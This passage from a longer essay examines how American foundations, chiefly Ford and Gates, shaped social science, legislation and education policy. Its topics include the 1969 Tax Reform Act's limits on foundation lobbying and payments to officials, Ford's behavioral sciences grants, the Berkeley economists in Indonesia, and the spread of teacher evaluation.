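In the 1960s Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat and veteran critic of banks, investigated foundations mainly as holders of wealth, examining which companies they owned, whom they traded with and how much tax they avoided. *Foundations and the Patman Committee Report*, a lawyer's assessment of his first instalment, describes the difficulty of getting away from its "political gloss". But Patman's questions about who owned which shares had answers, while Reece's questions about the direction of American thought mostly did not. Patman's work helped to put foundations on the agenda when Congress took up tax reform in 1969.

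A small set of grants made the hearings explosive. In June 1968 an assassin killed Senator Robert Kennedy, who was running for president. The Ford Foundation then gave travel and study awards to several people who had worked for him. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, had been national security adviser to Kennedy's brother John. Patman testified about foundations on 18 February 1969. Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969* puts the awards at just over $131,000 for six former aides. The total is not in dispute, but sources more often give the number of recipients as eight. The average award would then be about $16,400, well above what a typical American family earned in a year.

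Records confirm the payments but don't establish Ford's motive. Patman's side saw a foundation looking after one political family's staff, while a kinder reading is that Ford gave experienced public servants time to recover and study. Bundy's files don't settle the question, since they contain only occasional letters and memoranda about the awards, according to the archival catalogue SNAC's guide to them. The episode has little to do with manufactured consensus, because Ford was paying people who had just left a legislator's office, and nobody cited them afterwards as independent experts.

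Ford had also funded projects with more direct political effects, including an experiment in local control of schools in Brooklyn. Philanthropy Daily reports that a Cleveland civil rights group received $230,000 from Ford in 1967 and was active that year, when Carl Stokes was elected the first Black mayor of a major American city. Stokes won by 1,851 votes out of about 257,000. A voter drive could easily have decided an election that close, but showing that Ford's money did so would require knowing how many people voted who would otherwise have stayed home.

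A separate scandal concerned payments to people still in office. In May 1969 Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court after the press revealed that he had accepted $20,000 from the foundation of a financier under federal investigation. The Senate Finance Committee's *Improper Payments by Private Foundations to Government Officials* (1969) records a hearing held three weeks later on a bill to stop such payments.

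This time the foundations had their say in person. The heads of Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie were all on the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) witness list for 9 September. A month later, another witness told the Senate Finance Committee that the "substantial part" limit on lobbying was too vague. Many officials took it to mean about 10%, so the richest organisations could lobby the most. The witness put 10% of Ford's assets at about $3 million. (That was far too low. Even on the Cox Committee's figure of half a billion dollars, it would have been $50 million.)

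President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969. Philanthropy Daily notes that some people called the act's restrictions the "McGeorge Bundy amendments" because they thought Bundy's defiant testimony had pushed the House committee into them.

### What the 1969 Act forbids

The Act's main rules on political spending are in section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code. A private foundation that lobbies now owes a tax of 20% of what it spent, up from 10% in 1969, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe another 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the violation in time, it owes a further 100%, so in practice the tax works as a ban. Besides nonpartisan research and technical advice, the Act exempts lobbying in self-defence. Halden can't ask senators to ban night flights, but it can ask them to vote down a bill threatening its existence, powers or tax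 exemption.

Two other parts of section 4945 look like direct responses to Ford's grants. A foundation may earmark money for voter registration only if the group running the drive is nonpartisan, works in at least five states and doesn't confine itself to one election. No single exempt organisation may supply more than a quarter of that group's support. A drive limited to Cleveland in 1967 would have failed this test. The IRS must also approve a foundation's selection procedure as objective and nondiscriminatory before the foundation gives individuals money for travel or study. A procedure that chose people because they had worked for Robert Kennedy would probably not have been approved.

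Section 4941 covers payments to officials. It treats them as self-dealing, the category that also covers a foundation's deals with its own founder. Section 4946 defines who counts as an official:

- anyone elected to federal office, and presidential appointees in the executive and judicial branches
- political appointees in what the civil service calls Schedule C jobs, and federal employees paid at least the lowest senior executive salary, now roughly $150,000
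- staff of the House or Senate paid $15,000 a year or more
- state and local officeholders paid $20,000 a year or more
- the personal or executive assistants and secretaries of all these people.

In 1969, $15,000 was a senior aide's salary, equivalent to around $130,000 today. Congress has never raised the figure, so the rule now covers practically every full-time congressional employee.

The exceptions are narrow. A foundation may pay an official's actual fare for travel within the United States, plus other travel expenses of up to 125% of the federal government's maximum daily allowance. It may also give an official non-cash gifts worth up to $25 a year in total. Other exceptions cover some prizes open to the general public, scholarships at educational institutions, certain pensions and government training programmes. A foundation may also promise a job to an official who is leaving government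 within 90 days.

Suppose Halden invites a Senate aide who earns $80,000 to its spring conference in Chicago. Halden can pay for her flight from Washington and, within the limit, her hotel, but it can't pay her $2,000 to give a speech or fly her to a noise conference in Geneva. If she takes the $2,000 knowing it breaks the rule, she owes a tax of 10% for each year until she corrects it, and a Halden manager who knowingly approved the payment can owe 5%.

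The ban on paying officials would probably not have stopped the grants to Kennedy's former aides, which did much to bring about the Act. The aides were no longer officials if they had left the Senate payroll by the time Ford agreed to pay them. The rule on grants to individuals would have been the obstacle.

Section 4941 also doesn't bind public charities. Treasury regulations allow a private foundation to fund a charity that then pays government officials, if the foundation doesn't control the charity, doesn't earmark the grant for a named official and has no agreement that lets it determine who is chosen. The foundation may even have good reason to expect that particular officials will benefit, as long as the charity selects them independently. Later funders of policy fellows used this arrangement.

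## What the archives show about Ford-era social science

Historians have since read many of the memos and letters behind the foundations' written answers to Congress in 1954. Ford's are in the Rockefeller Archive Center in Sleepy Hollow, New York, along with interviews in which retired officers talked fairly freely about what they had been trying to do.

### The Behavioral Sciences Program

After Henry Ford died in 1947, the foundation his family had set up quickly became rich. By 1951 it had an estimated $417 million, more than the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation combined. Pooley (2016), in *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase*, reconstructs from the foundation's files how it decided to spend the money. The foundation set up a study committee of academics under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who later became its president. By January 1949 the committee had agreed to concentrate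 on social science.

The Ford Foundation disliked the term "social science". Donald Marquis, the committee's psychologist, worried that people would confuse it with socialism, as some members of Congress already did. He also wanted a break with older work, which he described as a mixture of common sense, philosophy, history, religion, wise advice "and some science". Ford settled on "behavioral sciences", which roughly meant the study of human conduct with surveys, experiments and statistics, often by teams from several disciplines.

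The Behavioral Sciences Program ran from 1951 to 1957 under Bernard Berelson, a specialist in mass communication. Hauptmann (2009), in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, puts its spending at around $24 million. Pooley gives almost $42 million, from an internal Ford appraisal of 1961, so the two may be counting different grants. The money went to projects such as these:

- Thirteen universities got between $100,000 and $300,000 each in 1950, before the programme formally existed. They hadn't applied for it.
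- Forty-five scholars got $5,500 each in 1952, eight of them at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Get Ford Grants* (1952).
- Summer courses taught mathematics to social scientists, who needed only one semester of college mathematics to get in.
- The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a residential research centre near Stanford, got $10.35 million.

The programme mostly passed over historical and philosophical work and research aimed at social reform. It also left economics and political science off its list of core disciplines, apparently because other Ford divisions had already claimed them. But political scientists received a larger share of the grants than anthropologists, whose discipline was on the list. Ford's definitions are therefore a poor guide to what it funded, and historians can learn more from the grant lists.

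The historian Mark Solovey's book *Shaky Foundations* (2013) examines Ford alongside two other new patrons of the period, the military and the National Science Foundation. According to Glander's review of the book, *Clearing the Ground for New Beginnings*, Solovey argues that all three favoured quantitative research modelled on the natural sciences and hoped to use it to manage social problems. They had no central direction, but Solovey finds "informal coordination" among them, and many of Ford's advisers and grantees were doing military or intelligence work at the same time. Glander objects that Solovey describes this faith in scientific method without treating it as an ideology in its own right. A funder can hold a strong view about method while sincerely believing that it has none, which matters for the charge against foundations.

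Marquis recalled in 1972 that he had used part of his Ford grant to protect Samuel Eldersveld, a young political scientist at the University of Michigan who did empirical research in a department that preferred history and theory. "The money kept him from being fired," Marquis said. Eldersveld later chaired the department.

Hauptmann, following the historian Rebecca Lowen, reports that Stanford administrators used Ford funds to hire behavioural researchers. When the political science department lost its theorist in 1957, it asked to hire one traditional theorist, Mulford Sibley, and one behaviouralist, Heinz Eulau. The provost, Frederick Terman, started his own search for a prominent behaviouralist to fill the theory post. The department hired both Sibley and Eulau, but Sibley didn't stay long, and by the mid-1960s behaviouralists dominated. Ford seems to have shifted Stanford's "center of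 gravity" roughly as the Cox Committee had asked about, with the administration's eager help. But Sibley was also an outspoken pacifist who campaigned against nuclear tests, so he might well have had trouble there even without Ford money.

Carnegie's files are more damaging than Ford's. *Carnegie, Ford, and the Rapid Rise of Behavioral Approaches* (Hauptmann 2018) shows that Carnegie's officers ran several projects from start to finish and deliberately presented them as the work of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), one of the "clearing houses" that later troubled the Reece Committee. One project was Stuart Chase's *The Proper Study of Mankind* (1948), a popular book praising social science. Charles Dollard, a Carnegie officer and later its president, took the lead in shaping and editing it. In 1967, Dollard said that he and his colleagues had been "propagandists for the behavioral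 sciences".

This is close to the fifth step of the charge, in which a funder cites its grantees' agreement as independent. Chase's readers would have assumed that the SSRC's enthusiasm was social scientists' own opinion of their field, and they had no reason to discount it. Still, Carnegie was promoting a way of doing research rather than a bill in Congress. It also worked with SSRC leaders who already agreed with it, so it did more to spread their opinion than to buy it.

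### What scholars would have thought anyway

Ford's influence is easiest to measure in vocabulary, and the foundation almost certainly spread the term "behavioral sciences". Pooley searched JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals, for that phrase and "behavioral science". The phrases appeared fewer than 15 times in the first five years after the war, almost 125 times in the next five, and 1,130 times from 1955 to 1959. Four scholars had used or promoted the term independently of Ford, so Pooley also checked every article up to 1955 for a connection to any of them, and found at most three connected articles in any year. The counts are not adjusted for the growth of the journals, but the journals did not grow ninefold in five years, as use of the phrases did.

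But adopting a label takes little commitment. The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport said in 1955 that he wasn't entirely happy with "behavioral science", but that foundations seemed to like it and psychologists would raise no objection "lest Cinderella miss her chance to ride in a golden coach". He was openly holding back a complaint for the sake of money. Universities didn't always do what Ford wanted either. Harvard used some of its 1950 grant for overhead, and Berkeley left its $300,000 untouched for eight years. A Ford evaluator guessed that at least a quarter of the first $3 million had gone to things Ford didn't intend.

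Hauptmann argues that Ford greatly sped up the rise of behaviouralism, the study of political attitudes and behaviour through surveys and statistics. Few political scientists had been asking for such a programme. Ford paid for new institutes outside the departments, and these offered research money and time off teaching. Leading departments that hired behaviouralists then trained their students in the same approach. This is much the same mechanism as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, where newcomers copy the methods of productive, well-funded researchers.

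There is also a strong case that Ford did not start the movement. Some political scientists had been studying voters and public opinion since the 1920s. Pooley thinks the movement took shape during the Second World War, when hundreds of social scientists worked together on propaganda and morale, and that Ford gave it a name when it was already under way. Military money would have supported much of it without Ford.

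Pooley and Solovey (2010), in *Marginal to the Revolution*, found that nearly all leading economists stayed out of the behavioural science movement, though they were just as fond of mathematics as its members. So a discipline could become mathematical without Berelson's programme. The comparison is rough, because economists had their own large grants from another part of Ford.

The archives record what Ford's officers wanted, whom they paid, whom they turned down and what they said about it in private, and on those points they are far better evidence than public statements. Their main limit is that they can't show what a scholar like Eldersveld would have believed if Ford had not existed. An officer's private opinion that a grant transformed a field doesn't help much either, because officers had reasons to exaggerate their own importance, and Marquis and Berelson were both looking back after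 many years.

The grantees' papers help a little. Hauptmann used Berkeley's as well as Ford's, and found that in 1958 a Berkeley administrator warned a new institute to be ready to defend its decisions to class projects as "behavioral". The warning is good evidence that Ford's preferences affected how Berkeley described its research, but weaker evidence that they affected the research itself. Comparing the thirteen universities with similar ones that got nothing could show more, but Ford picked prominent universities, which might have taken up a new method early anyway.

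Trustees nervous about attacks from Congress closed the programme in 1957, after Gaither, who had protected it, stepped down as president. Use of the term kept growing for more than a decade afterwards, which suggests that by then people were using it for reasons other than Ford's money.

### The Berkeley economists in Indonesia

Ford's training programme in Indonesia had a more visible result, because its graduates went on to run the country's economy. Indonesia had very few economists of its own when it won independence from the Netherlands in 1949, and its universities still relied on Dutch professors. From the mid-1950s Ford paid the University of California, Berkeley, to send replacements to the economics faculty in Jakarta, while the faculty's junior staff went to Berkeley for graduate degrees. The project cost $2.5 million and produced about forty economists.

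In October 1965, after a failed coup by a group of officers, the army turned on the Indonesian Communist Party. Soldiers and militias killed at least half a million people, and General Suharto gradually took power from President Sukarno. Suharto then gave several of the Berkeley economists the government's most important economic jobs. Widjojo Nitisastro ran the planning agency, Ali Wardhana became finance minister, and Mohammad Sadli oversaw foreign investment. Critics called them the "Berkeley Mafia".

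The journalist David Ransom made the best-known accusation against Ford, first in a magazine in 1970 and then in a book chapter. *Ford Country* (Ransom, 1975) describes the training as part of a twenty-year strategy to build an elite that would open Indonesia to American companies. His evidence comes mainly from interviews, many with people who had worked on the project, some of whom spoke very frankly.

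John Howard, who directed Ford's international training programme, said Ford felt it was "training the guys who would be leading the country" once Sukarno was gone. Howard recalled that when Sukarno threatened to stop the teaching of Western economics, Ford threatened to withdraw all its programmes, and Sukarno backed down. Bruce Glassburner, a Berkeley professor who chaired the project, said that when they were under pressure to change the curriculum, they put the word "socialism" into as many course titles as they could and tried to leave the teaching unchanged.

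Glassburner saw this as protecting academic standards, and it may have been. But the project was also tied to one side of Indonesian politics. The dean in Jakarta, Sumitro Djojohadikusumo, joined a regional rebellion against Sukarno and then fled to Singapore, where he stayed in touch with the faculty. Len Doyle, the project's first chairman, thought the university shouldn't be involved in a rebellion and refused to hire Americans close to Sumitro. Berkeley recalled Doyle after one year instead of two. Ford's representative, Michael Harris, told Ransom that the problem was between Doyle and the faculty.

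Ransom's case is much weaker on the coup than on the economists' training. Some of the economists taught at the army's staff college from 1962, the year the last of the Berkeley team left Jakarta. Ford's new representative said they taught the "economic aspects of defense". Guy Pauker, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, said they studied Indonesia's future political problems for the army, and an American defence attaché said they helped with its contingency planning. So the economists were probably advising the generals before 1965. But the connection ran through Pauker and an Indonesian colonel he had brought to RAND, and nothing in those interviews shows Ford planning a coup or expecting a massacre. The subtitle of Scott (2014), *North American Universities and the 1965 Indonesian Massacre*, separates "Indonesian Guilt" from "Western Responsibility", and paying for economics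 degrees falls far short of either.

There is also little sign that Ford bought anyone's opinion. Sumitro had told an audience in Washington in 1949, years before the project began, that his kind of socialism included free access to Indonesia's resources and incentives for foreign investors. His party won only about 2% of the vote in the 1955 election, but according to Doyle, he thought it could have influence far beyond its votes by putting people in key positions. Ford gave this small group doctorates, American contacts and control of the country's main economics faculty. This was selective funding on a large scale, and it worked only because the army later took power and needed economists.

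The Ford Foundation's *Celebrating Indonesia* (2003), by contrast, places the foundation's half-century in the country in a history of "nation-building, development and modernization". Indonesia did need economists and was looking abroad for people to replace the Dutch. The advice may also have been good, since inflation fell from more than 600% in 1966 to around 10% in 1969. Economists from other universities might have recommended much the same policies, which foreign lenders were pressing for. If so, Ford affected who gave the advice more than its content.

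### Gray Areas and the War on Poverty

Ford's most direct effect on American law came through an experiment in city neighbourhoods. In the late 1950s its staff, led on urban matters by Paul Ylvisaker, came to believe that cities everywhere were struggling to absorb rural migrants. They had in mind Black southerners and Puerto Ricans in the United States, and villagers moving to Delhi in India. Collings-Wells's *Developing communities* shows from Ford's files that officials regularly called these newcomers "backward". Their remedy was to involve residents in improving their own neighbourhoods, which was supposed to modernise their outlook and prevent crime.

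Ford tried this in Delhi from 1958, and soon afterwards in five American cities under the name Gray Areas. The historians Daniel Immerwahr and Nicole Sackley trace the idea to projects in Indian villages, while another historian, Collings-Wells, thinks Ford's urban work in the two countries developed together.

The route from Ford's model into law is easier to follow. President Johnson declared a War on Poverty in January 1964, and his officials, advised by Ylvisaker, needed a programme within months. Richard Boone, who had worked at Ford before joining the government, kept pressing for residents to have a role in it. The Economic Opportunity Act, passed that August, created local Community Action agencies and required the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that regrets the episode, says the administration seized on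 Ford's model because it was the handiest, and that the federal government then took over Ford's five pilots.

This looks a lot like Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy. Johnson already wanted to fight poverty, so Ford didn't need to change anyone's mind about the goal. It had a design, some working examples and people who could explain them.

Ford then lost control of the idea. Its staff had expected residents to organise around rubbish collection, remedial teaching and sewing classes, but many residents cared more about landlords and the police. In New York, Mobilization for Youth, which Ford had also supported, was coordinating rent strikes and boycotts by the mid-1960s. The Metropole's *From Community Action to Community Policing* (2019) describes similar conflicts in Gray Areas cities and in the new federal agencies, and the embarrassment many people at Ford felt about their part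 in starting it all.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped draft the Act as a Labor Department official, wrote the classic attack on it, *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969). He argued that the drafters had agreed on a phrase but meant different things by it. To Ylvisaker's people at Ford, community action meant getting a city's existing institutions to work together. Others wanted to bring new groups into local power, and followers of the organiser Saul Alinsky wanted the poor to confront those who held it. Moynihan also thought officials had mistaken a theory for knowledge. Social scientists had plausible ideas about why young people in poor neighbourhoods turned to crime, but nobody had shown that organising the neighbourhood would help. He concluded that social science was better suited to measuring the results of policies than to designing them.

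The first of these criticisms describes a kind of false consensus that the models of selected experts don't cover. Even if every adviser had been sincere and no funder had selected any of them, officials would still have seen more agreement than there was, because the wording was vague enough for everyone to accept. The second criticism is hard to dispute, because Gray Areas had been running for only about three years when Congress acted, too short a time to find out whether a neighbourhood programme reduces poverty.

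Moynihan was not a neutral witness, though, because his department had wanted a programme centred on jobs and had lost. He probably also exaggerated how common the conflicts were. In 1967 Congress allowed local governments to take control of their Community Action agencies, and the great majority chose not to, which suggests that most mayors did not feel threatened by them.

### The hegemony thesis

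Some scholars, mostly on the left, think cases like these fit a single pattern. They draw on Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, in which a ruling group keeps its position less by force than by getting everyone else to accept its view of the world as common sense. Robert Arnove set out the argument in his edited collection *Philanthropy and Cultural Imperialism* (1980). Edward Berman applied it to foundations and American foreign policy, and Donald Fisher to Rockefeller's support for social science between the wars. In *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), Inderjeet Parmar adds that the networks of scholars and officials were often the foundations' real achievement, even where a programme failed at its stated aim.

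In this theory, a foundation decides which questions get money, builds the institutes that study them, and trains the people who will later referee the papers and hire the next generation, all without needing to bribe or deceive anyone. After a while, other questions look eccentric. Peter Seybold writes in his chapter of Arnove's book that Ford's ability to build institutions allowed it to "set the agenda for social science research in the United States". Hauptmann quotes this passage with some sympathy.

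The thesis explains several things that the bribery theory can't, such as why so many grantees were sincere and why a change could outlast the funding. It also accounts well for Carnegie's quiet use of the SSRC and for hiring at Stanford. But some versions overreach. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control*, for example, says that for a time private foundations were the only source of funds for this research. Federal support did drop after 1945, but by the late 1940s the military and the State Department were paying for a lot of social science, so scholars who disliked Ford's priorities could seek funding elsewhere, though not always from more liberal funders.

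The sociologist Martin Bulmer challenged Fisher in the journal *Sociology* in 1984. Their exchange concerned Rockefeller, but it also applies to Ford. Bulmer thought Fisher had overstated the foundations' unity and control and understated the social scientists' part in shaping what happened. Ford's files support him on both points. Robert Hutchins, one of Ford's associate directors, called the behavioural sciences "utter nonsense" and insisted that the record show he had nothing to do with hiring Berelson. Paul Hoffman, Ford's president, reportedly thought the field a good one in which to "waste millions and get nothing". The trustees closed the programme after six years.

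Grantees also changed Ford's plans to suit themselves. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton proposed that the centre near Stanford should train advanced graduate students and young scholars. Other social scientists, including Herbert Simon and Edward Shils, defeated the proposal, and the centre became a place for established scholars to write. Berelson complained that it had turned into "a kind of retreat". A review in *Science* of Solovey's *Shaky Foundations* similarly describes social scientists throughout the period as neither naive nor greedy masterminds.

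The historians Barry Karl and Stanley Katz objected to the class analysis itself. They argued in the 1980s that private foundations took on planning and research that a stronger state might have done, because Americans had long distrusted national government. This helps explain why the foundations had so much room to act, but it doesn't excuse what they did with that freedom. Karl and Katz also doubted that the country had a single ruling class coherent enough to use its foundations as an instrument. Trustees can still share assumptions about the world without forming a class conspiracy.

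A defender of Fisher could fairly reply that all these quarrels took place within narrow limits. Hutchins and Berelson disagreed about statistics, but neither proposed giving the money to Marxists. One way to test this reply is to check whether Ford ever funded people who rejected its general outlook.

### When Ford paid its critics

Ford several times funded scholars who disagreed with the ideas behind its work. The Brazilian case is the hardest to reconcile with the hegemony thesis. After the military government forced Fernando Henrique Cardoso and other left-wing professors out of the University of São Paulo in 1969, they founded a research centre called CEBRAP, which Ford helped to fund. Cardoso was already a leading critic of the modernisation theory behind much of Ford's work abroad. He and Enzo Faletto had written a book arguing that poor countries' problems came partly from their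 dependence on rich ones. Ford's money can't have produced that opinion, because Cardoso held it before CEBRAP existed, and it seems an unlikely one for Ford to select if its goal was to make American capitalism look like common sense.

Supporters of the thesis answer that funding critics is a way of taming them. Cardoso's record fits this view, since he privatised state companies after becoming president of Brazil in 1995. But he took office a quarter of a century after the first grants, following years of very high inflation and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Many people on the left who had no contact with Ford also changed their minds about markets in those years.

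Ford's dealings with the Black Power movement raise the same problem. Karen Ferguson's *Top Down* (2013) describes how McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president from 1966, worked directly with activists who called for separatism and helped to establish Black studies programmes at universities. Ferguson thinks Bundy hoped this would restore faith in liberal ideas of equal opportunity. If so, it is decent evidence for the taming theory, because it shows what Bundy was trying to do. Determining whether he succeeded would take evidence about the activists.

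If a foundation's grants to allies and to opponents both count as evidence of hegemony, then grants can't be evidence either way. A testable theory would have to predict that opponents become milder after they are funded, compared with similar critics who got no money, or that the foundation drops those who don't.

Ford's arms-control grants offer a small test of whether foundation money made researchers less critical of government policy. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista 2025) describes how in 1973 Bundy, who had helped to expand the Vietnam War as national security adviser, had Ford fund university centres to train a new generation of arms-control experts. One grant went to Cornell's Peace Studies Program, whose first project, published the year before, was a study of the American air war in Indochina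 by opponents of the war. Cornell researchers remained willing to oppose government policy, and in the 1980s the university's physicists helped to organise a national boycott of research on President Reagan's missile defence plan. By then another foundation, MacArthur, was supporting the programme.

Evangelista, who teaches at Cornell and draws partly on personal experience, also sees some merit in the thesis. He writes that arms control turned out to be a conservative alternative to disarmament because the treaties of the 1970s regulated the arms race without ending it. Ford also gave much more to the insiders. Cornell got $400,000 over five years, while Harvard, where Bundy had been a dean, got $3 million for a centre that hosted more than 400 research fellows in its first quarter-century and produced a secretary of defense.

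## Teacher evaluation in the United States: one policy followed from grant to result

Ford's Gray Areas programme became the model for a federal law within about three years, before anyone could tell whether it reduced poverty. Much the same happened in 2009 to an idea about teacher evaluation that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was promoting. In this case, researchers later studied each stage: the grants, the witnesses in Congress, the states' new rules and the effect on pupils.

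### Rating teachers by their pupils' progress

In the early 2000s, American school districts mostly paid teachers by seniority and degrees, and principals rated nearly all of them satisfactory. Reformers wanted to judge teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved. The best-known method was value-added modelling, developed by the statistician William Sanders. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023), a critical history from Rutgers University, explains that these models use pupils' earlier scores to estimate how much a teacher contributed to their progress.

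Suppose a model predicts that a class will average 500 points this year, and the class averages 506. The teacher's value added is 6 points. The method's main attraction is that it does not penalize teachers for taking on pupils who start far behind. But its results also depend on luck. If pupils typically land 30 points above or below their predicted scores for reasons unrelated to the teacher, the average for a class of 25 will typically be off by about 6 points. An ordinary teacher would then score +6 or better about one year in six, and might receive a bonus because of chance.

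Robert Gordon, Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger made the case for a national policy in a 2006 paper for the Hamilton Project, part of the Brookings Institution. They argued that experience soon stops making teachers more effective. They proposed a federally funded trial in up to ten states, which would give bonuses to highly effective teachers in poor schools and deny tenure to highly ineffective ones. Slow Boring's *Why teacher evaluation reforms flopped*, by a former believer in the reforms, describes the paper as the intellectual blueprint for President Obama's policy. Obama spoke at the Hamilton Project's launch and named Gordon as one of the people whose ideas he had taken.

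According to Education Week (2013), Bill Gates summoned Kane to a New York hotel in 2007 and brought a copy of the paper covered in handwritten notes. Kane had published his opinion before Gates took an interest in it, so in this case the researcher seems to have persuaded the funder.

The Gates Foundation's *Foundation Commits $335 Million to Promote Effective Teaching and Raise Student Achievement* (2009) announced two projects, including Measures of Effective Teaching, a $45 million study that planned to enrol 3,700 teachers. Harvard Magazine (2025) puts the foundation's commitment at $60 million. Researchers tested the teachers' pupils, asked them about their classes, and filmed lessons for trained raters to score. Cantrell, the foundation's research chief, told a House committee that the three measures helped predict which teachers would raise the scores of later pupils.

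That finding is about identifying good teachers, and a district might do that accurately and still not know how to get more of them. The other project, the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, tested whether acting on the ratings would help. School districts in Hillsborough County (Florida), Memphis and Pittsburgh, along with four non-profits that ran groups of charter schools, agreed to use ratings when they hired, trained, paid and dismissed teachers. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*, put the total cost at $597 million, of which Gates paid $237 million. The rest came mainly from the sites' own budgets, federal grants and other local sources.

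### How 44 states came to adopt it

In 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law of more than $800 billion. The Education Department, under Arne Duncan, used $4.35 billion of it for a competition called Race to the Top, in which states scored points for reforms that included using pupils' results to evaluate teachers. The recession had left many states desperate for money. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required schools to make every pupil proficient by 2014, which was unrealistic. The department later also let states escape this requirement if they committed to new teacher evaluations.

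Gates helped states enter the competition. The foundation first picked 15 states and offered each up to $250,000 for consultants (Education Week, 2009). It then extended the offer to the other 35 if they met eight conditions, which mirrored the department's criteria (McNeil, 2009, *Gates Broadening 'Race to Top' Aid*). In the end, Gates backed 24 of the 47 applicants and 9 of the 12 winners (Cavanagh, 2010, *Race to Top*). So 38% of the applicants with Gates money won, compared with 13% of the others.

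Those percentages don't show that the money helped. A spokesman said the foundation had chosen states in "good strategic alignment" with its own goals. Since the department had much the same goals, these states would probably have done better than the rest anyway. But the help was cheap compared with the $4.35 billion that the department was offering, since 24 grants of $250,000 come to $6 million.

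*Philanthropy Gets in the Ring* (Hess 2012) explains why funders came to favour this approach. Reported foundation giving to schools in 2010 was less than 0.2% of what the country spent on them. A foundation could pay for a few good programmes or try to change the rules for spending the rest of the money.

People moved between the two organisations as well. McNeil and Sawchuk (2013), in *Ed. Department, Gates Plans for Teachers Converge*, name two former Gates employees who took senior jobs at the department: Jim Shelton, its second-in-command, and Margot Rogers, an early chief of staff to Duncan. Another chief of staff came from a group that had received about $80 million from Gates. Brad Jupp, an adviser at the department, said that Gates deserved credit for influencing it, as did many other factors, and called the overlap "more coincidence than conspiracy". (Education Week, which published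 most of this reporting, had itself received more than $7 million from Gates, and disclosed it.)

Jupp's account is believable. Obama knew Gordon's work through Brookings, and his administration might well have rewarded teacher evaluation even if Gates had never read the paper. Vicki Phillips, the foundation's own director of college-ready programmes, credited the administration for the speed, describing its approach as an "accelerant" for the foundation's projects.

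The policy spread fast. According to the Center for American Progress (2015), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, states made most of the changes that Race to the Top rewarded before anyone had spent any of its money. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 states and Washington, DC, put major reforms into effect between 2009 and 2017. By August 2010, when the department had named its 12 winners, Measures of Effective Teaching was only halfway through its two planned school years, and the Intensive Partnerships had barely begun.

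### Who spoke for it in Congress

Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn (2021), in *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy*, studied congressional testimony on teacher quality from 2003 to 2015 and conducted 60 interviews with policy insiders. Witnesses whose organisations had received philanthropic grants were more likely to support teacher evaluation policies, though the abstract gives no figure for the difference. Whether witnesses mentioned specific research in their testimony was not a factor in their support.

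An earlier analysis of the testimony showed a similar pattern. In a 2018 interview with the education magazine Kappan, Reckhow said that being a Gates grantee was one of the factors most strongly associated with a witness's support for teacher evaluation, and probably the strongest. Neither the witness's party nor whether the witness worked in schools had the strongest association.

The result about research shows little about the quality of the studies, because mentioning research would make no difference if supporters and opponents cited studies equally often, however good the studies were. Reckhow's account of which studies witnesses cited is more troubling. While Race to the Top was on the agenda, they tended to rely on a short list from think tanks and advocacy groups that had received major foundation funding. A member of Congress who heard five witnesses cite the same report might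 have counted each citation as separate evidence.

From 2008, Gates and the Broad Foundation, another large education funder, also moved money from local groups to national advocacy organisations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Reforming the Education Debate*. Some of the groups they funded testified five or six times in twelve years. At one House hearing described in NCTQ's *Congress gets a lesson on teacher quality*, the four witnesses were a Tennessee school superintendent, a human resources officer from Houston, a French teacher from Indianapolis and a representative of the Gates Foundation. NCTQ, which favoured the policy, called the testimony "overwhelmingly in favor". The members at least knew that one witness worked for Gates, but they would have found it harder to discount a witness whose organisation had a grant that nobody mentioned.

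None of this shows that Gates's funding changed anyone's opinion. As with Halden's grant records, the pattern would look the same if the funder had looked for groups that already agreed. Congressional committees also choose their witnesses, and a chairman who likes a policy will tend to invite people who like it too.

Dates would help distinguish these explanations, because funding shifted in the middle of the period. If a group praised teacher evaluation in 2005 and got its first Gates grant in 2009, its history fits selective funding, as Kane's does. A group that opposed the idea until it got its grant would instead fit purchase or persuasion.

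Some of the agreement probably came from persuasion. In *Building Consensus*, Galey-Horn, Reckhow and colleagues analysed testimony from 200 hearings between 2001 and 2015 and found that "idea brokers" helped policymakers converge on similar reforms by connecting people with different preferences. Even when a foundation pays these brokers, they still have to convince people.

Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange also had foundation funding. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Financing the Policy Discourse*, which describes their grant, says they expected to find that foundation-funded research gained influence by giving policymakers new concepts and language. The foundation may have picked scholars who already believed in foundation influence, but congressional testimony is public, so anyone who doubts their result can code the testimony again.

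Scholars who disagree with a foundation can normally hope for a government grant, or the reverse, but this was harder for critics of teacher evaluation because its two largest funders were Gates and the federal government. Hess, who liked most of these reforms, warned in 2012 of an "amiable conspiracy of silence" among experts who wanted to stay on good terms with funders. Tompkins-Stange's book *Policy Patrons* reports what insiders said about such pressure. Hess advised foundations to stop collaborating explicitly with the federal government.

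### What happened to the pupils

The Gates Foundation asked the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the Intensive Partnerships. Their six-year study, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), reported that the sites had built the rating systems and used them in decisions about staff. But pupils' achievement and dropout rates were not dramatically better than at similar sites outside the initiative, and poor pupils from minority groups had no better access to effective teachers.

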